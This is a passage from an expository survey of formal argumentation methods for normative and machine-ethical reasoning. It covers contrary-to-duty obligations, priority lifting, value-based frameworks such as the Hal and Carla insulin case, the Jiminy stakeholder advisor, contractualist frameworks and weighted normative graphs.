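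The owner, however, no longer has an all-things-considered obligation to have no dog. Beirlaen and Straßer reject this obligation because an obligation nobody can act on cannot guide action. Their reasoning seems right for a robot choosing its next move. It is less satisfactory for a landlord deciding whether the owner should pay a fine, or for Ross, who would expect the broken duty to still have some moral effect.

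### Duties that lead to further violations

In the basic framework, an obligation can survive even if it leads to another obligation that someone has already violated. Suppose you are giving a party. If you invite Peggy, you ought to invite Quincy, and if you invite Quincy, you ought to invite Ruth. But Ruth and Peggy do not get on, so if you invite Ruth, you ought not to invite Peggy. You have already invited Peggy and cannot take it back. This settled fact defeats the duty not to invite Peggy, but the duties to invite Quincy and Ruth remain.

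Beirlaen and Straßer think a more cautious reasoner might reject these two duties as well, because they commit you to a duty you have already broken. To model this, they add "shadow arguments", which can attack obligations but never support any. The settled fact that Peggy is invited generates a shadow argument that attacks the argument for the duty not to invite her, and every sub-argument leading up to it. This removes the duties to invite Quincy and Ruth. Shadow arguments work the same way for chains that lead to a conflict between obligations.

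Shadow arguments can remove too much. This invented case has the structure of another of Beirlaen and Straßer's examples. A care home ought to admit visitors, and it ought to serve lunch. If it does both, it ought to open the large dining room, and if it opens the dining room, there ought to be no building work there. But building work is under way there and cannot stop. The home also ought to check residents' allergies if it serves lunch. Shadow arguments remove all these duties, including lunch and the allergy check, because each is part of the chain leading to the duty that the home cannot meet, or depends on part of that chain. Most people would drop the duty to open the dining room and keep the duty to serve lunch.

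In return, shadow arguments give the framework cautious monotonicity, which the basic version lacks. This means that if the program has derived two obligations, a designer can add one of them as a norm without losing the other. Beirlaen and Straßer also chose a separate operator for doubt partly so that others could define narrower versions of the attack.

### Fallback duties and permissions

Governatori and colleagues treat contrary-to-duty obligations differently, by writing the fallback into the norm. An obligation rule can have a chain c₁ ⊗ c₂ as its conclusion, which means that c₁ is obligatory and, if someone violates it, c₂ is obligatory as the next best thing. For the house, the chain would be "no dog ⊗ warning sign".

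An argument for putting up a sign needs a companion argument that there is a dog. An argument and all the companions it requires form what Governatori and colleagues call its agglomeration set. The program accepts the argument only if it can answer every attack on any member of that set.

In this system, only another statement about duties or permissions can attack an obligation, so the fact that there is a dog does not attack the obligation to have no dog. Both obligations therefore stand, and the landlord can see from the output that the owner has broken one and must now fulfil the other.

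The system also covers permission, which Beirlaen and Straßer leave for later work. A strong permission comes from a rule that explicitly grants it, and a weak permission is the absence of a duty to the contrary. Suppose the owner may fix a sign to the front wall or, failing that, to the gate, if there ought to be a sign and there is no duty to keep the wall bare. The argument for using the wall needs other arguments to establish that there is a dog and that the wall need not stay bare.

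An explicit permission not to do something conflicts with a duty to do it, so either can block the other. "No duty to do it" and "no duty to refrain" no longer conflict, as they wrongly did under Dennis and Perea del Olmo's definition. But the published list of conflicts seems to be mistaken in making "smoking is not permitted" conflict with "one ought not to smoke", since these normally hold together.

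### How closely the arguments match defeasible logic

Governatori and colleagues state no theorem linking their system to deontic defeasible logic. *Stable Normative Explanations* (Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) gives one for a simpler language, as groundwork for studying explanations that still hold when new facts are added. This language has no strict rules, defeaters or fallback chains, and no rule can conclude a fact or its negation. An action counts as obligatory if the program can justify an argument for it. By the theorem, a conclusion is justified exactly when it is defeasibly provable in defeasible logic (+∂), and rejected exactly when it is demonstrably unprovable there (−∂).

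Getting this match required changing Dung's test for accepting an argument. An invented hospital case shows the difference. A patient with a fever ought to be isolated, but a distressed patient ought not to be. Anyone who ought to be isolated ought not to have visitors, and a dying patient ought to have visitors. One patient is feverish, distressed and dying, and the hospital has set no priorities among these norms.

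With Dung's grounded semantics, the two arguments about isolation attack each other and are undecided. The argument against visitors depends on isolation, so it is undecided too, and this keeps the argument for visitors undecided. In defeasible logic, the tie makes the duty to isolate demonstrably unprovable, so the rule against visitors never applies and the patient ought to have visitors. Di Florio and colleagues reproduce this result by letting an argument withstand an attack if there is a counterargument to one of the attacker's sub-arguments, even when that counterargument is itself tied.

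It's not obvious which result is better. Defeasible logic lets the family in, but does so by treating an unresolved question about infection as if it had been answered in their favour.

### Arguments that a norm does not apply

Beirlaen and Straßer's fact attack removes the duty to have no dog, but no argument has the conclusion that the norm against dogs is the one to set aside. Van Berkel and Strasser (2022), in *Reasoning With and About Norms in Logical Argumentation*, make such conclusions derivable. They want a program to be able to explain why an obligation holds despite contrary norms, which requires reasons why those norms fail.

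In their deontic argument calculi, an argument has reasons on the left of an arrow and at most one conclusion on the right. A pair (φ, ψ) is the norm that, given φ, it ought to be that ψ. Labels mark other statements as facts, obligations or constraints, where a constraint is something that the obligations must be consistent with. In the house with the dog, the derivation runs as follows:

1. The norm against dogs is a reason for the obligation to have no dog.
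2. The obligations must be consistent with the fact that there is a dog. The norm and this constraint are therefore inconsistent reasons, which the calculus writes as an argument with nothing on the right.
3. If a set of reasons is inconsistent, at least one norm in it is inapplicable. The calculus moves the norm to the right and negates it. The result is an argument from the constraint to the conclusion that the norm against dogs does not apply.

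This last argument attacks every argument that uses the norm. If the owner asks why the rule about dog-free houses does not require removing the sign, the program can answer that the rule depends on the norm against dogs, which does not apply because there is a dog. All attacks in the calculi are undercuts like this one, because a rebuttal opposes a conclusion without identifying the faulty reason.

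Van Berkel and Strasser prove that the calculi match a large class of constrained input/output logics, an established family of logics for norms. These logics select the largest sets of norms whose combined output is consistent with the constraints, and each stable extension corresponds to one such set. The older logics yield the same obligations as the calculi, but they do not show why a particular norm was excluded.

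These reasons are less informative when two duties are evenly matched. Smith ought to return a weapon he has borrowed, but its owner is planning a crime, which Smith ought to prevent. He cannot do both. In one argument, the duty to prevent the crime applies, so the duty to return the weapon does not. In another, the reverse holds. This gives two stable extensions, and the only explanation for each choice is that Smith made it. Van Berkel and Strasser leave priorities to future work.

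As with Horty's delivery robot, a program that accepts every conclusion that all extensions support will still conclude that Smith ought to do one or the other, even though no single argument for this conclusion is in both extensions.

Their approach also differs from ASPIC+ on whether a conflict that follows from fulfilling a duty counts against that duty. Suppose someone ought to visit her grandmother, ought to bring a cake if she visits, and ought not to bring a cake. ASPIC+ requires the visit, since no argument opposes it. The calculi can derive that the visiting norm does not apply, because it is inconsistent with the two cake norms taken together, so some stable extensions do not require the visit. ASPIC+ seems right here. But suppose a surgeon ought to operate, ought to give blood if she operates, and ought not to give blood because the patient has refused it. The conflict over giving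 blood is a good reason to doubt the duty to operate. The two cases have the same logical form, so a designer who wants both answers has to add something about the content of the norms.

### When rules have priorities but arguments conflict

Designers usually rank rules, but attacks hold between arguments, which may each contain several rules of different rank. A program therefore has to "lift" the ranking from rules to arguments. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, say that there is no agreement on the best way to do this. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) lists two principles among the most popular: last link, which makes an argument as strong as its final defeasible rule, and weakest link, which makes it as strong as its weakest rule.

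A standard puzzle shows how much depends on the choice. Corporal O'Reilly has orders from three officers, and it is winter:

- The Captain, the lowest in rank (1), orders that the heating be on in winter.
- The Major (2) orders that the window be shut in winter.
- The Colonel (3) orders that the window be open whenever the heating is on.

The argument for opening the window uses the Captain's order and then the Colonel's, so its ranks are 1 and 3. The argument for shutting it uses only the Major's order, with rank 2. If the arguments are compared by their last links, the argument for opening wins, 3 to 2, and O'Reilly ought to open the window. If they are compared by their weakest links, it loses, 1 to 2, and he ought to keep the window shut.

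The systems already described give different verdicts in this case. Defeasible logic compares only the two rules whose conclusions conflict, so it follows the last link, and the window is opened. Beirlaen and Straßer use the weakest link when they add priorities, so the window stays shut. They mention the last link and a strongest-link principle as alternatives.

Liao and colleagues connect the weakest-link and last-link principles to three procedures for deriving obligations from ranked norms. Greedy repeatedly applies the highest-ranked norm whose condition holds, unless doing so would cause a contradiction. Reduction starts from a guessed outcome, treats every norm that the outcome triggers as unconditional, and keeps the guess if applying those norms by rank gives the same outcome. Optimization goes through the norms from the highest rank down and keeps each one that is consistent with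 those already kept. Liao and colleagues prove that if no two norms have equal rank, weakest link reproduces Greedy and last link reproduces Reduction. Reproducing Optimization requires extra defeats that reject every argument that uses a discarded norm.

| Procedure | What O'Reilly ought to do | Whose order he then breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy (weakest link) | Heating on, window shut | The Colonel's |
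| Reduction (last link) | Heating on, window open | The Major's |
| Optimization | Window shut | The Captain's, if he leaves the heating off |

If the aim is to break the least important order, Optimization does best and the weakest-link principle does worst. The last-link principle also has an odd result, because the Captain, who cannot overrule the Major directly, does so by giving an order that triggers the Colonel's.

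One reply is that the choice should depend on the subject matter. Modgil and Prakken give the example of a professor who snores in a university library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour (the weakest rule), people who misbehave may be denied access (the strongest), and professors may not be denied access (in between). If the arguments are compared by their last links, the professor may be denied access, but if they are compared by their weakest links, he may not. Some argue that the last link is better for legal and other normative rules, because the conflict is between two rules about access, not over what counts as misbehaviour. Modgil and Prakken then give an example with the same structure but different content. Someone born in Scotland is probably Scottish, Scots usually like whisky, and fitness lovers usually don't. Here the weakest link seems better, since doubt about whether the person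 is Scottish should carry over to the conclusion about whisky.

This advice is sensible for arguments of one kind, but machine ethics has to deal with arguments that combine factual and moral steps. In Mrs A's case, the argument for treatment starts with a blood test, infers anaemia and then bleeding, and concludes that there is a duty to save her life. A shaky diagnosis would not weaken that duty under the last-link principle. It would under the weakest-link principle, but the program would then be comparing the reliability of a medical generalisation with the moral importance of a patient's refusal on a single scale. A designer could use the weakest link for the medical steps and the last link for the moral ones, but would still have to decide how certain the diagnosis must be before the duty to treat counts.

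A designer who has chosen a principle must still choose how to compare sets of rules. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) defines both principles with two comparisons. Under the "elitist" comparison, a set is weaker than another if one of its members is weaker than every member of the other set. Under the "democratic" comparison, it is weaker if each of its members is weaker than some member of the other set. The two principles and two comparisons combine to give four standard liftings. According to *Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic* (2015), none of the four always reproduces the verdicts of prioritised default logic, an older method of reasoning with ranked defaults.

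In one of its counterexamples, two arguments start with the same weak rule, from a to b. One then goes from b to c by a middling rule, and the other goes from b to ¬c by a strong one. The elitist weakest link produces a tie because both arguments contain the weak rule, so neither has a rule weaker than every rule in the other. But the arguments differ only in their second rule, and one of those is stronger. Liao and colleagues avoid the problem by ignoring shared rules in the comparison, and they use this version of the weakest link for Greedy.

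Another reply is to take the ordering from the content of the norms instead of a ranking supplied in advance. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) pursues this aim, and Beirlaen and Straßer show how it works for specificity. A cook with carrots in the garden ought to buy fennel for soup, but a cook with both carrots and celery ought not to, because celery can replace the fennel. The second norm has the more specific condition, so an argument based on it attacks one based on the first, but not vice versa. The method works only when one set of facts is logically stronger than the other. Both of O'Reilly's arguments start from the same fact, that it is winter, so specificity cannot determine what he should do with the window.

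## Arguments from values and from several stakeholders

A program could compare the orders of O'Reilly's officers by rank, but moral considerations are rarely ranked. Another way to decide which attacks succeed is to look at what each argument protects. Alerting the nurse protects the patient's health and staying silent protects her privacy, so someone who cares more about health has a reason to side with the argument for alerting the nurse.

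### Attacks that depend on the audience

Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* extends Dung's theory to give people a rational basis for choosing between positions that the attacks alone leave equally tenable. A value-based argumentation framework labels every argument with the value it promotes. An audience is a person or group with a ranking of those values. Argument X defeats argument Y for an audience if X attacks Y and the audience does not rank Y's value above X's. Attacks that fail are deleted, and one of Dung's semantics is applied to the remaining framework.

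In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon explains why an argument's success should vary with the audience. In many practical disputes, neither side can prove the other wrong, so people argue to persuade. Following the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, he holds that an argument's strength in such disputes depends on the social values it advances.

If we remove the priority given to privacy in the care robot example, V (report missed doses) and P (the patient asked for privacy) attack each other and are tied. An audience that ranks health above privacy accepts V, and an audience with the opposite ranking accepts P. A strict ranking of values breaks every cycle of attacks that involves two or more values, because somewhere in the cycle an argument for a lower value attacks one for a higher value, and that attack fails.

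Some verdicts are the same for every audience. Atkinson and Bench-Capon label statements of fact with the value "truth", which every audience ranks first, because people can choose what they want but not what is true. If F (the patient signed a form authorising alerts) has this label, it defeats P for every audience, so they all accept V. R is harder to label, because it combines a medical fact with the view that danger to her life suspends her request. If the designer labels R "life", an audience that ranks privacy above life will still accept P when F is absent. In ASPIC+, by contrast, an undercut like R succeeds regardless of preferences.

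Whether an attack succeeds sometimes depends on the circumstances rather than the audience. For example, an objection might count at one stage of a legal procedure but not at another. In *From Contexts to Values*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) give an efficient procedure for checking whether such differences can be captured by assigning each argument one value and re-ranking the values in each context. They find that this is rarely possible and that the chances fall fast as the number of contexts grows. One reason is that if two attacks both run from a privacy argument to a health argument, no re-ranking can make one succeed and the other fail.

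### An argument scheme for action

A value-based framework takes the labels as given. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon connect arguments to values through a scheme, a template for constructing arguments of a certain kind. Their earlier paper, *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, applies such a scheme to a moral problem. It follows the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that people facing a serious moral question should reason about the particular situation first and only then condense the answer into a principle. Moral principles are therefore a product of the reasoning, whereas the systems in the previous two sections start from them.

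The problem concerns Hal and Carla, who are both diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without some. Carla has insulin in her house, but Hal does not have permission to enter. The legal theorist Coleman argued that Hal may take the insulin but should compensate her. Christie replied that Hal would be justified even if he were too poor to pay, since nobody should die because of poverty. Christie concluded that Hal has no obligation to pay even if he can.

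Atkinson and Bench-Capon represent each situation as a state, which records whether each person has insulin, has money and is alive. Because the outcome can depend on what both people do, each transition between states corresponds to a joint action, such as Hal taking the insulin while Carla does nothing. The model also records whether each transition promotes, demotes or does not affect each of two values, life and freedom. A person loses freedom by running out of money. The model counts each value separately for Hal and Carla.

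The argument scheme then has the following form:

- The circumstances are R.
- Doing A would lead to new circumstances S.
- S would realise a goal G.
- G would promote a value V.
- Therefore, we should do A.

A negative version of the scheme recommends an action because it avoids a state that would demote a value. The scheme separates S, G and V because a new state usually differs from the old one in many ways, only some of which matter to the person acting. If Hal takes the insulin, S is the whole resulting state, G is that Hal is alive, and V is the value of his life.

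The attacks come from seventeen critical questions. Some challenge the facts or the predicted consequences. Others are about whether another action would achieve the same goal, whether the action has a side effect that demotes a value, or whether the value is legitimate. Atkinson and Bench-Capon added the last question, whether the other person will do her part, for joint actions. Each objection becomes an argument with its own value and is open to further questions. For example, the question about side effects leads from "take the insulin to save Hal's life" to the objection "do not take it, because Carla will die if she has no money to replace it". A question about the facts then leads to the reply that she does have money.

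### What Hal should do

The full framework contains thirteen arguments. Six of them, slightly simplified, carry most of the dispute:

- Take: Hal should take the insulin, or he will die (Hal's life).
- Spare: Hal should not take it if Carla has no money, or she will die (Carla's life). This attacks Take.
- Pay: Hal should take it and compensate Carla (Carla's life and freedom). This attacks Spare.
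- Buy: Hal should take it and Carla should buy some more (Carla's life and, if he has money to keep, Hal's freedom). This attacks Spare, and Buy and Pay attack each other.
- Keep: Hal should not compensate her, or he will have no money (Hal's freedom). This attacks Pay.
- Leave: if only Carla has money, Hal should not take the insulin, or she will have to spend it (Carla's freedom). This attacks Take.

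The remaining arguments are mostly about who has money, and they rule out proposals that nobody could carry out. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that everyone ranks a person's life above that same person's freedom, and they consider five orders that respect this. Applying their conditions to each order gives these verdicts for Hal, if he knows all the facts:

| Hal's order | Neither has money | Only Carla has money | Only Hal has money | Both have money |
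| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal: both lives, then both freedoms | Don't take it | Take it | Take it and pay | Take it, paying is optional |
| Self-interested: his life, her life, his freedom, her freedom | Take it | Take it | Take it and pay | Take it, don't pay |
| Selfish: his life, his freedom, her life, her freedom | Take it | Take it | Take it, don't pay | Take it, don't pay |
| Noble: her life, his life, her freedom, his freedom | Don't take it | Take it | Take it and pay | Take it and pay |
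| Sacrificial: her life, her freedom, his life, his freedom | Don't take it | Don't take it | Take it only if he pays | Take it only if he pays |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon identify the equal order with morality. Under this order, Hal must pay if Carla would otherwise die, as Coleman holds, but Christie is also right that he need not always pay when he can.

The equal order's first verdict is the least convincing. If neither has money, one of them will die, and the two lives rank equally, yet the verdict is that Hal should let himself die. This is because Spare attacks Take and Take does not attack Spare. When Atkinson and Bench-Capon discuss possible laws for the same case, they treat Hal's death and Carla's as equally bad outcomes. If the two arguments attacked each other, the equal order would produce a tie, which would fit that judgement better. One could defend the one-way attack by arguing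 that Hal would be causing Carla's death, whereas she would only be failing to prevent his. But neither value expresses that distinction, so only the direction of the attack represents it.

Hal also doesn't know whether Carla has money. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore count an action as justified only if one value order supports it in every situation he might be in. If Hal has money, he should take the insulin in both situations under the equal order, but he has to pay only if Carla has no money. Only the selfish order supports not paying in both situations, so he should pay to be safe. If Hal has no money, the equal order supports conflicting actions. He can justify taking the insulin by putting his own life first, or leaving it by ranking Carla's money above his life. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call taking it "morally excusable" because leaving it would be too much to ask of him.

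An action's moral status depends on which order justifies it. An action is obligatory if the equal order justifies it. Otherwise, it is excusable if the self-interested order justifies it, praiseworthy if the noble order does, and beyond the call of duty if the sacrificial order does. An action that only the selfish order justifies is prudent but not permissible.

Computer simulations of the case, with a somewhat more detailed set of states, gave the expected results. In a later simulation, the government could give people insulin and fine Hal for taking Carla's without compensating her. It could then keep both of them alive, but Carla never bought insulin if she expected to get it free, and Hal paid her voluntarily only if he was noble or sacrificial. Such simulations help predict how people with given values would respond to a policy. They are not evidence that the verdicts are morally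 right, because the simulated agents reason with the same scheme and value orders that produced the verdicts.

### Jiminy and its stakeholders

In Hal's case, a single reasoner considers everyone's interests. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) instead gives each party affected by a machine its own set of norms. The advisor looks for recommendations that do not conflict. It tries three methods in turn and ranks the parties only in the last.

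Their main example is a smart speaker made by a company registered in Norway. The speaker collects user data, and the data indicate a grave danger to society. Three stakeholders supply norms:

- The law: the speaker should comply with the law, and a company doing business in Norway should comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation.
- The user: a device that collects data should protect its users' privacy, and a device that learns of a grave danger should report it.
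- The manufacturer: a device that detects such a danger should collect data without asking permission, and being registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

The manufacturer's second norm is constitutive, meaning it classifies a situation without requiring anything. Other norms are permissive and create exceptions. Facts, classifications and permissions override obligations, but two obligations start out equal.

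The designer also lists which obligations conflict. Protecting privacy conflicts with complying with the law and with collecting data without permission, and collecting data without permission also conflicts with complying with the GDPR. The obligations in each of these pairs attack each other. Protecting privacy also attacks reporting the danger, and collecting data without permission attacks complying with the law, but these two attacks go only one way.

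Considered separately, the law recommends compliance, the manufacturer recommends collecting data, and the user recommends privacy, because the user's privacy norm defeats the user's own reporting norm. Every pair of recommendations conflicts. Jiminy then goes through its three stages, using the preferred semantics in this example:

| Stage | Change to the framework | Obligations in each preferred extension |
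| --- | --- | --- |
| Relate the arguments | Adds attacks between different stakeholders' arguments | {collect, report} or {privacy} |
| Combine the norms | Adds arguments that draw on several stakeholders' norms, with their attacks | {law, report, GDPR}, {collect, report} or {privacy, GDPR} |
| Apply priority rules | Removes or reverses some attacks | {law, report, GDPR} |

At the first stage, the manufacturer's argument for collecting data can defeat the user's privacy argument, and this reinstates the user's argument for reporting the danger. The law's argument is in neither extension, because each contains an argument that defeats it. The dilemma remains, since Jiminy cannot recommend both collecting data without permission and protecting privacy.

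At the second stage, the manufacturer's classification and the law's norm about Norwegian business combine to give an argument for complying with the GDPR. Neither stakeholder could have built this argument alone. It attacks the argument for collecting data and so defends the law's general argument. This makes the dilemma worse, because there are now three options instead of two.

Combining norms can also resolve a dilemma. In a variant of the example, the law permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect privacy. Liao and colleagues report a single extension for this variant, in which the speaker complies with the law and reports the danger. This result seems to need an attack that is missing from their published list of conflicts. On that list, the permission defeats the privacy argument but not the argument for collecting data, which then defeats the argument for complying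 with the law. There is still only one extension, but the speaker now collects data without permission and reports the danger.

The third stage uses Jiminy's own priority rules, which depend on the context. The law takes priority over the manufacturer if the device collects data, and over the user if there is a grave danger. If there is no grave danger, the user takes priority over the law. Here, the privacy and data collection arguments' attacks on the law's general argument fail, and the law's general argument now attacks the data collection argument. The data collection argument also loses its attack on the GDPR argument. Jiminy keeps a set of arguments only if the set is still an extension under the priorities it contains, and only {law, report, GDPR} meets this condition.

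The duty to report the danger comes from the user, not the law. It survives because the law's argument defeats the user's other argument, for privacy. The speaker therefore complies with the GDPR, a data protection regulation, but does not protect its user's privacy. This odd result arises because the designer treated obeying the law and protecting privacy as incompatible. If the speaker had established that there was no danger, the same rules would have ranked the user above the law. The speaker would then have protected privacy and complied with the GDPR, even though the argument for complying with the law would have failed.

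Liao and colleagues include a safeguard against stakeholders using their own classifications to gain priority. Suppose the law takes priority in emergencies. The law's norms classify a situation as an emergency, but the user's norms provide an argument that defeats this classification. Without the safeguard, Jiminy could accept the classification, give the law priority because of it, and then use that priority to dismiss the user's objection. The safeguard requires the classification to be acceptable before any priorities apply. If the two classifications are tied, however, the law's can still remain as one of two options.

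A designer can let Jiminy stop at the first stage that leaves no dilemma. Liao and colleagues suggest this for sensitive applications, because it favours a stakeholder only when strictly necessary. For urgent decisions, such as those of a self-driving car, Jiminy could go through as many stages as time allows. Liao and colleagues expect later stages to give better recommendations in general, although the second stage of their own example suggests otherwise. They leave the question of when each stage is sure to succeed to future work. If a dilemma remains after the third stage, one option is to let the machine choose freely.

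*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes Jiminy's main advantage as keeping the stakeholders separate, which makes the norms flexible and modular. A change in the law, for example, would not require rewriting the user's norms. Support for Jiminy so far comes from worked examples and proofs, not trials with real stakeholders.

### Reasonable rejection as a contest between reasons

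Whereas Jiminy's priority rules rank whole stakeholders, *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) compares the reasons of individual people. It draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, according to which an act is permissible if it can be justified to others by principles that no one could reasonably reject. Scanlon requires the reasons for rejection to be personal (they concern the interests of someone affected), individual (they don't add up many people's small losses) and generic (they would apply to anyone in the same position, not only to someone with unusual preferences).

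In the framework, everyone affected by a single action can raise reasons for or against it, but nobody proposes a principle. The closest thing to a principle is a general rule such as "do not disclose information that its owner considers private". The designer writes these rules, and the framework never tests whether anyone could reasonably reject them.

In the worked example, a household assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and has to decide whether to tell the smoker's partner. The calculation has three steps:

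1. Filter the reasons. Each person assigns the information a weight for each value, and a weight below 2 is too low to count. The smoker gives it 3 for privacy and 2 for autonomy, and the partner gives it 1 for privacy and 2 for autonomy. The partner's privacy reason therefore drops out.
2. Build the arguments. The information is about the smoker and would go to someone else, so the smoker has a privacy argument against telling. The partner would receive the information and could make better-informed choices, which gives an autonomy argument for telling. The smoker's autonomy reason leads to no argument, because that rule covers only the person receiving the information.
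3. Compare the arguments. Each one has the weight of its single moral reason, attached to its final rule, and the framework compares them by the last-link principle. Since 3 is greater than 2, the smoker's argument defeats the partner's, and the grounded semantics accepts it. The assistant keeps the secret.

If the smoker had consented to disclosure, that consent would undercut the privacy argument and the assistant would tell the partner. If the two weights were equal, the arguments would tie and the assistant would get no answer. Ten more people with autonomy arguments of weight 2 would make no difference, because the framework never adds reasons together.

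Marcos-Vidal and colleagues adapted the filter from *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+* (2024), by Wallner, Wyner and Zurek. In that paper's method, each person has a separate framework, and the group accepts only what is accepted in every framework. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues think this is often too cautious for moral questions, so they put everyone's reasons into one framework, where a stronger reason can defeat a weaker one. Suppose a driverless car can avoid a pedestrian only by swerving and scratching its paintwork. With separate frameworks, the owner's weak objection might prevent agreement on swerving, even though the pedestrian has a far stronger reason in favour.

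The cigarette example is the only test they report. They cite psychological research suggesting that people trust humans and social robots that reason in a contractualist way more than those that reason in a utilitarian or deontological way. This research gives some support for starting from contractualism, but not for this way of computing it.

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between the weights and reasonable rejection is still informal. The weights are also in tension with Scanlon's requirement that reasons be generic. The values are general, but each person sets their own weights, so two smokers in identical positions could get different verdicts because one of them minds more.

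### Who sets the ranking

A common objection to all three approaches is that ranking the values, stakeholders or reasons already settles the moral question, and the argumentation only works out the consequences. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) contains a clear example, a dispute between a bank and a customer over an unauthorised payment. Customer protection ranks first, and the paper notes that this reveals the favoured party before anyone has considered all the arguments.

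An earlier version of Jiminy was open to the same objection. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) gives the example of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana and has to decide whether to alert the police. One preferred extension supports alerting them and the other opposes it. The program chooses between the extensions using a ranking of values, given in advance, that puts legality first. Under the democratic comparison, the extension for alerting the police wins. Under the elitist comparison, the two extensions tie because both include the lowest-ranked value, health.

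The 2023 version has no fixed ranking of values or stakeholders because people may not agree on one. Its priorities depend on the situation, and Jiminy uses them only if the first two stages fail, as they did in the speaker example. Liao and colleagues say the priority rules depend on the domain, and they assume someone has supplied them.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the most principled answer, at least for rankings of people. They argue that, in the abstract, anyone might turn out to be Hal or Carla, so there is no reason to put either first. This argument does not show that life matters more than freedom, a ranking they take from a shared culture, and it cannot settle disagreements about values. It seems reasonable to accept their ranking of life above money, but a ranking of privacy against safety would be much harder to take for granted.

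Marcos-Vidal and colleagues let the affected people express the strength of their own reasons, so no outsider has to rank them. But they concede that people could manipulate the result. For example, the smoker's partner could report an autonomy weight of 4 instead of 2 and find out about the cigarette. They also expect that in practice designers would usually set the weights or infer them from context, which returns the moral decision to the designer.

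The objection is strongest for conflicts that facts and exceptions don't settle. A signed form can settle the care robot's question for every audience, and Hal's verdict when neither person has money depends on the direction of an attack as well as on the ranking. For the remaining cases, a designer can at least check how much the choice of ranking matters. *Disagree and Commit* (2025) defines degrees of agreement between agents who rank values differently. A rough version of the same idea is to count the value orders that lead to a verdict. Hal should take the insulin under four of the five orders if only Carla has money, but under only two if neither has any. Relying on the second verdict therefore requires much more justification for the chosen order, although the count doesn't show which order is right.

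## Weighing reasons with numbers

The contractualist framework compares individual reasons one against another, but many moral decisions seem to depend on the combined weight of the reasons on each side. Some researchers therefore give each reason a number and have a program add the numbers up.

### Why winning and losing arguments don't add up

Suppose the care robot's patient has asked for privacy, which is a reason of strength 3 against alerting a nurse. She has missed a dose and is unsteady on her feet, each a reason of strength 2 for an alert. If an argument defeats another only when it is at least as strong, the privacy argument defeats both of the others and neither defeats it. The robot doesn't alert a nurse, even though the reasons for an alert add up to 4.

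A designer can fix this case by adding an argument that combines the two reasons and ranking it above the privacy argument. But every combination needs its own argument and rank, and ten reasons on one side have 1,023 combinations. Horty's theory has a similar difficulty. Alcaraz and colleagues point out that it represents the strength of reasons only by a partial order, which at most ranks one reason above another, so it has no natural way to combine weights.

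The labels do not distinguish an outweighed reason from a defeated one, which also matters when further reasons come in. Suppose two reasons for an alert, with a combined strength of 4, outweigh the patient's request, which has a strength of 3. A further reason of strength 2 against the alert, such as that the nurse is busy with an emergency, would add to the request and reverse the verdict, 5 to 4. But if the patient has signed a form authorising alerts, her request has no force, and the new reason would be outweighed, 4 to 2.

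### The weighing model of reasons

Many philosophers picture moral decisions as weighing reasons on a pair of scales. A reason is a fact that counts for or against an action, and it has a weight. The reasons for the action go in one pan and the reasons against it in the other. The action is obligatory if the reasons for it weigh more, forbidden if the reasons against it weigh more, and optional if the pans balance.

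This model doesn't specify which facts are reasons, so it is compatible with rival moral theories. A utilitarian can treat the consequences of an act as the only reasons and their severity as the weights. A follower of Ross would also count promises and debts of gratitude as reasons.

Some facts affect the verdict without being reasons themselves. An undercutter removes a reason's weight, an attenuator reduces it, and an amplifier increases it. Among philosophers, extreme atomists think a reason's weight never changes with context, while extreme holists think a fact can count for an act in one situation and against it in another. Alcaraz and colleagues take a middle position, in which every reason has a default weight and any departure from it must come from an undercutter, attenuator or amplifier. They credit this view to the philosopher Chris Tucker, whose *A Holist Balance Scale* describes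 a reason's practical significance in a context, its "embedded weight", as a function of its unchanging default weight and the context.

### Normative graphs

Alcaraz and colleagues turn this picture into a data structure that they call a normative graph. It is a pair (O, Δ), where O is the set of options, exactly one of which the agent will take, and Δ is a set of considerations. Each consideration has the form (p, c, w, x):

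- p is a fact.
- c is what the fact bears on. For a reason, this is an option. For an undercutter, attenuator or amplifier, it is another consideration.
- w is the default weight, which is zero or more.
- x is the type: reason for, reason against, amplifier, attenuator or undercutter.

An undercutter can have its own undercutter. The graph must be finite and have no cycles, so some considerations are not affected by any others. Their final weights equal their default weights, and the program works back from these considerations to the reasons.

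Let w(δ) be the default weight of a consideration δ and f(δ) its final weight. Let u(δ) be 0 if any undercutter of δ has a positive final weight, and 1 otherwise. The additive function is then:

f₁(δ) = u(δ) × max(0, w(δ) + Σ f₁(a) − Σ f₁(b))

The first sum is over the amplifiers a of δ and the second is over its attenuators b. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps the weight from becoming negative, so an attenuator cannot turn a reason for an act into a reason against it.

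The other three functions multiply the default weight instead. In the table, S⁺ and S⁻ are the total final weights of the amplifiers and attenuators. The last column shows each function's result for an invented reason with a default weight of 4, two amplifiers of weight 2 and one attenuator of weight 1.

| Function | Final weight if no undercutter applies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additive (f₁) | max(0, w + S⁺ − S⁻) | 7 |
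| Multiplicative (f₂) | w, multiplied by 1 + a for each amplifier of weight a and divided by 1 + b for each attenuator of weight b | 18 |
| First mixed (f₃) | w × (1 + S⁺) / (1 + S⁻) | 10 |
| Second mixed (f₄) | w × (1 + S⁺ − S⁻) if S⁺ ≥ S⁻, otherwise w / (1 + S⁻ − S⁺) | 16 |

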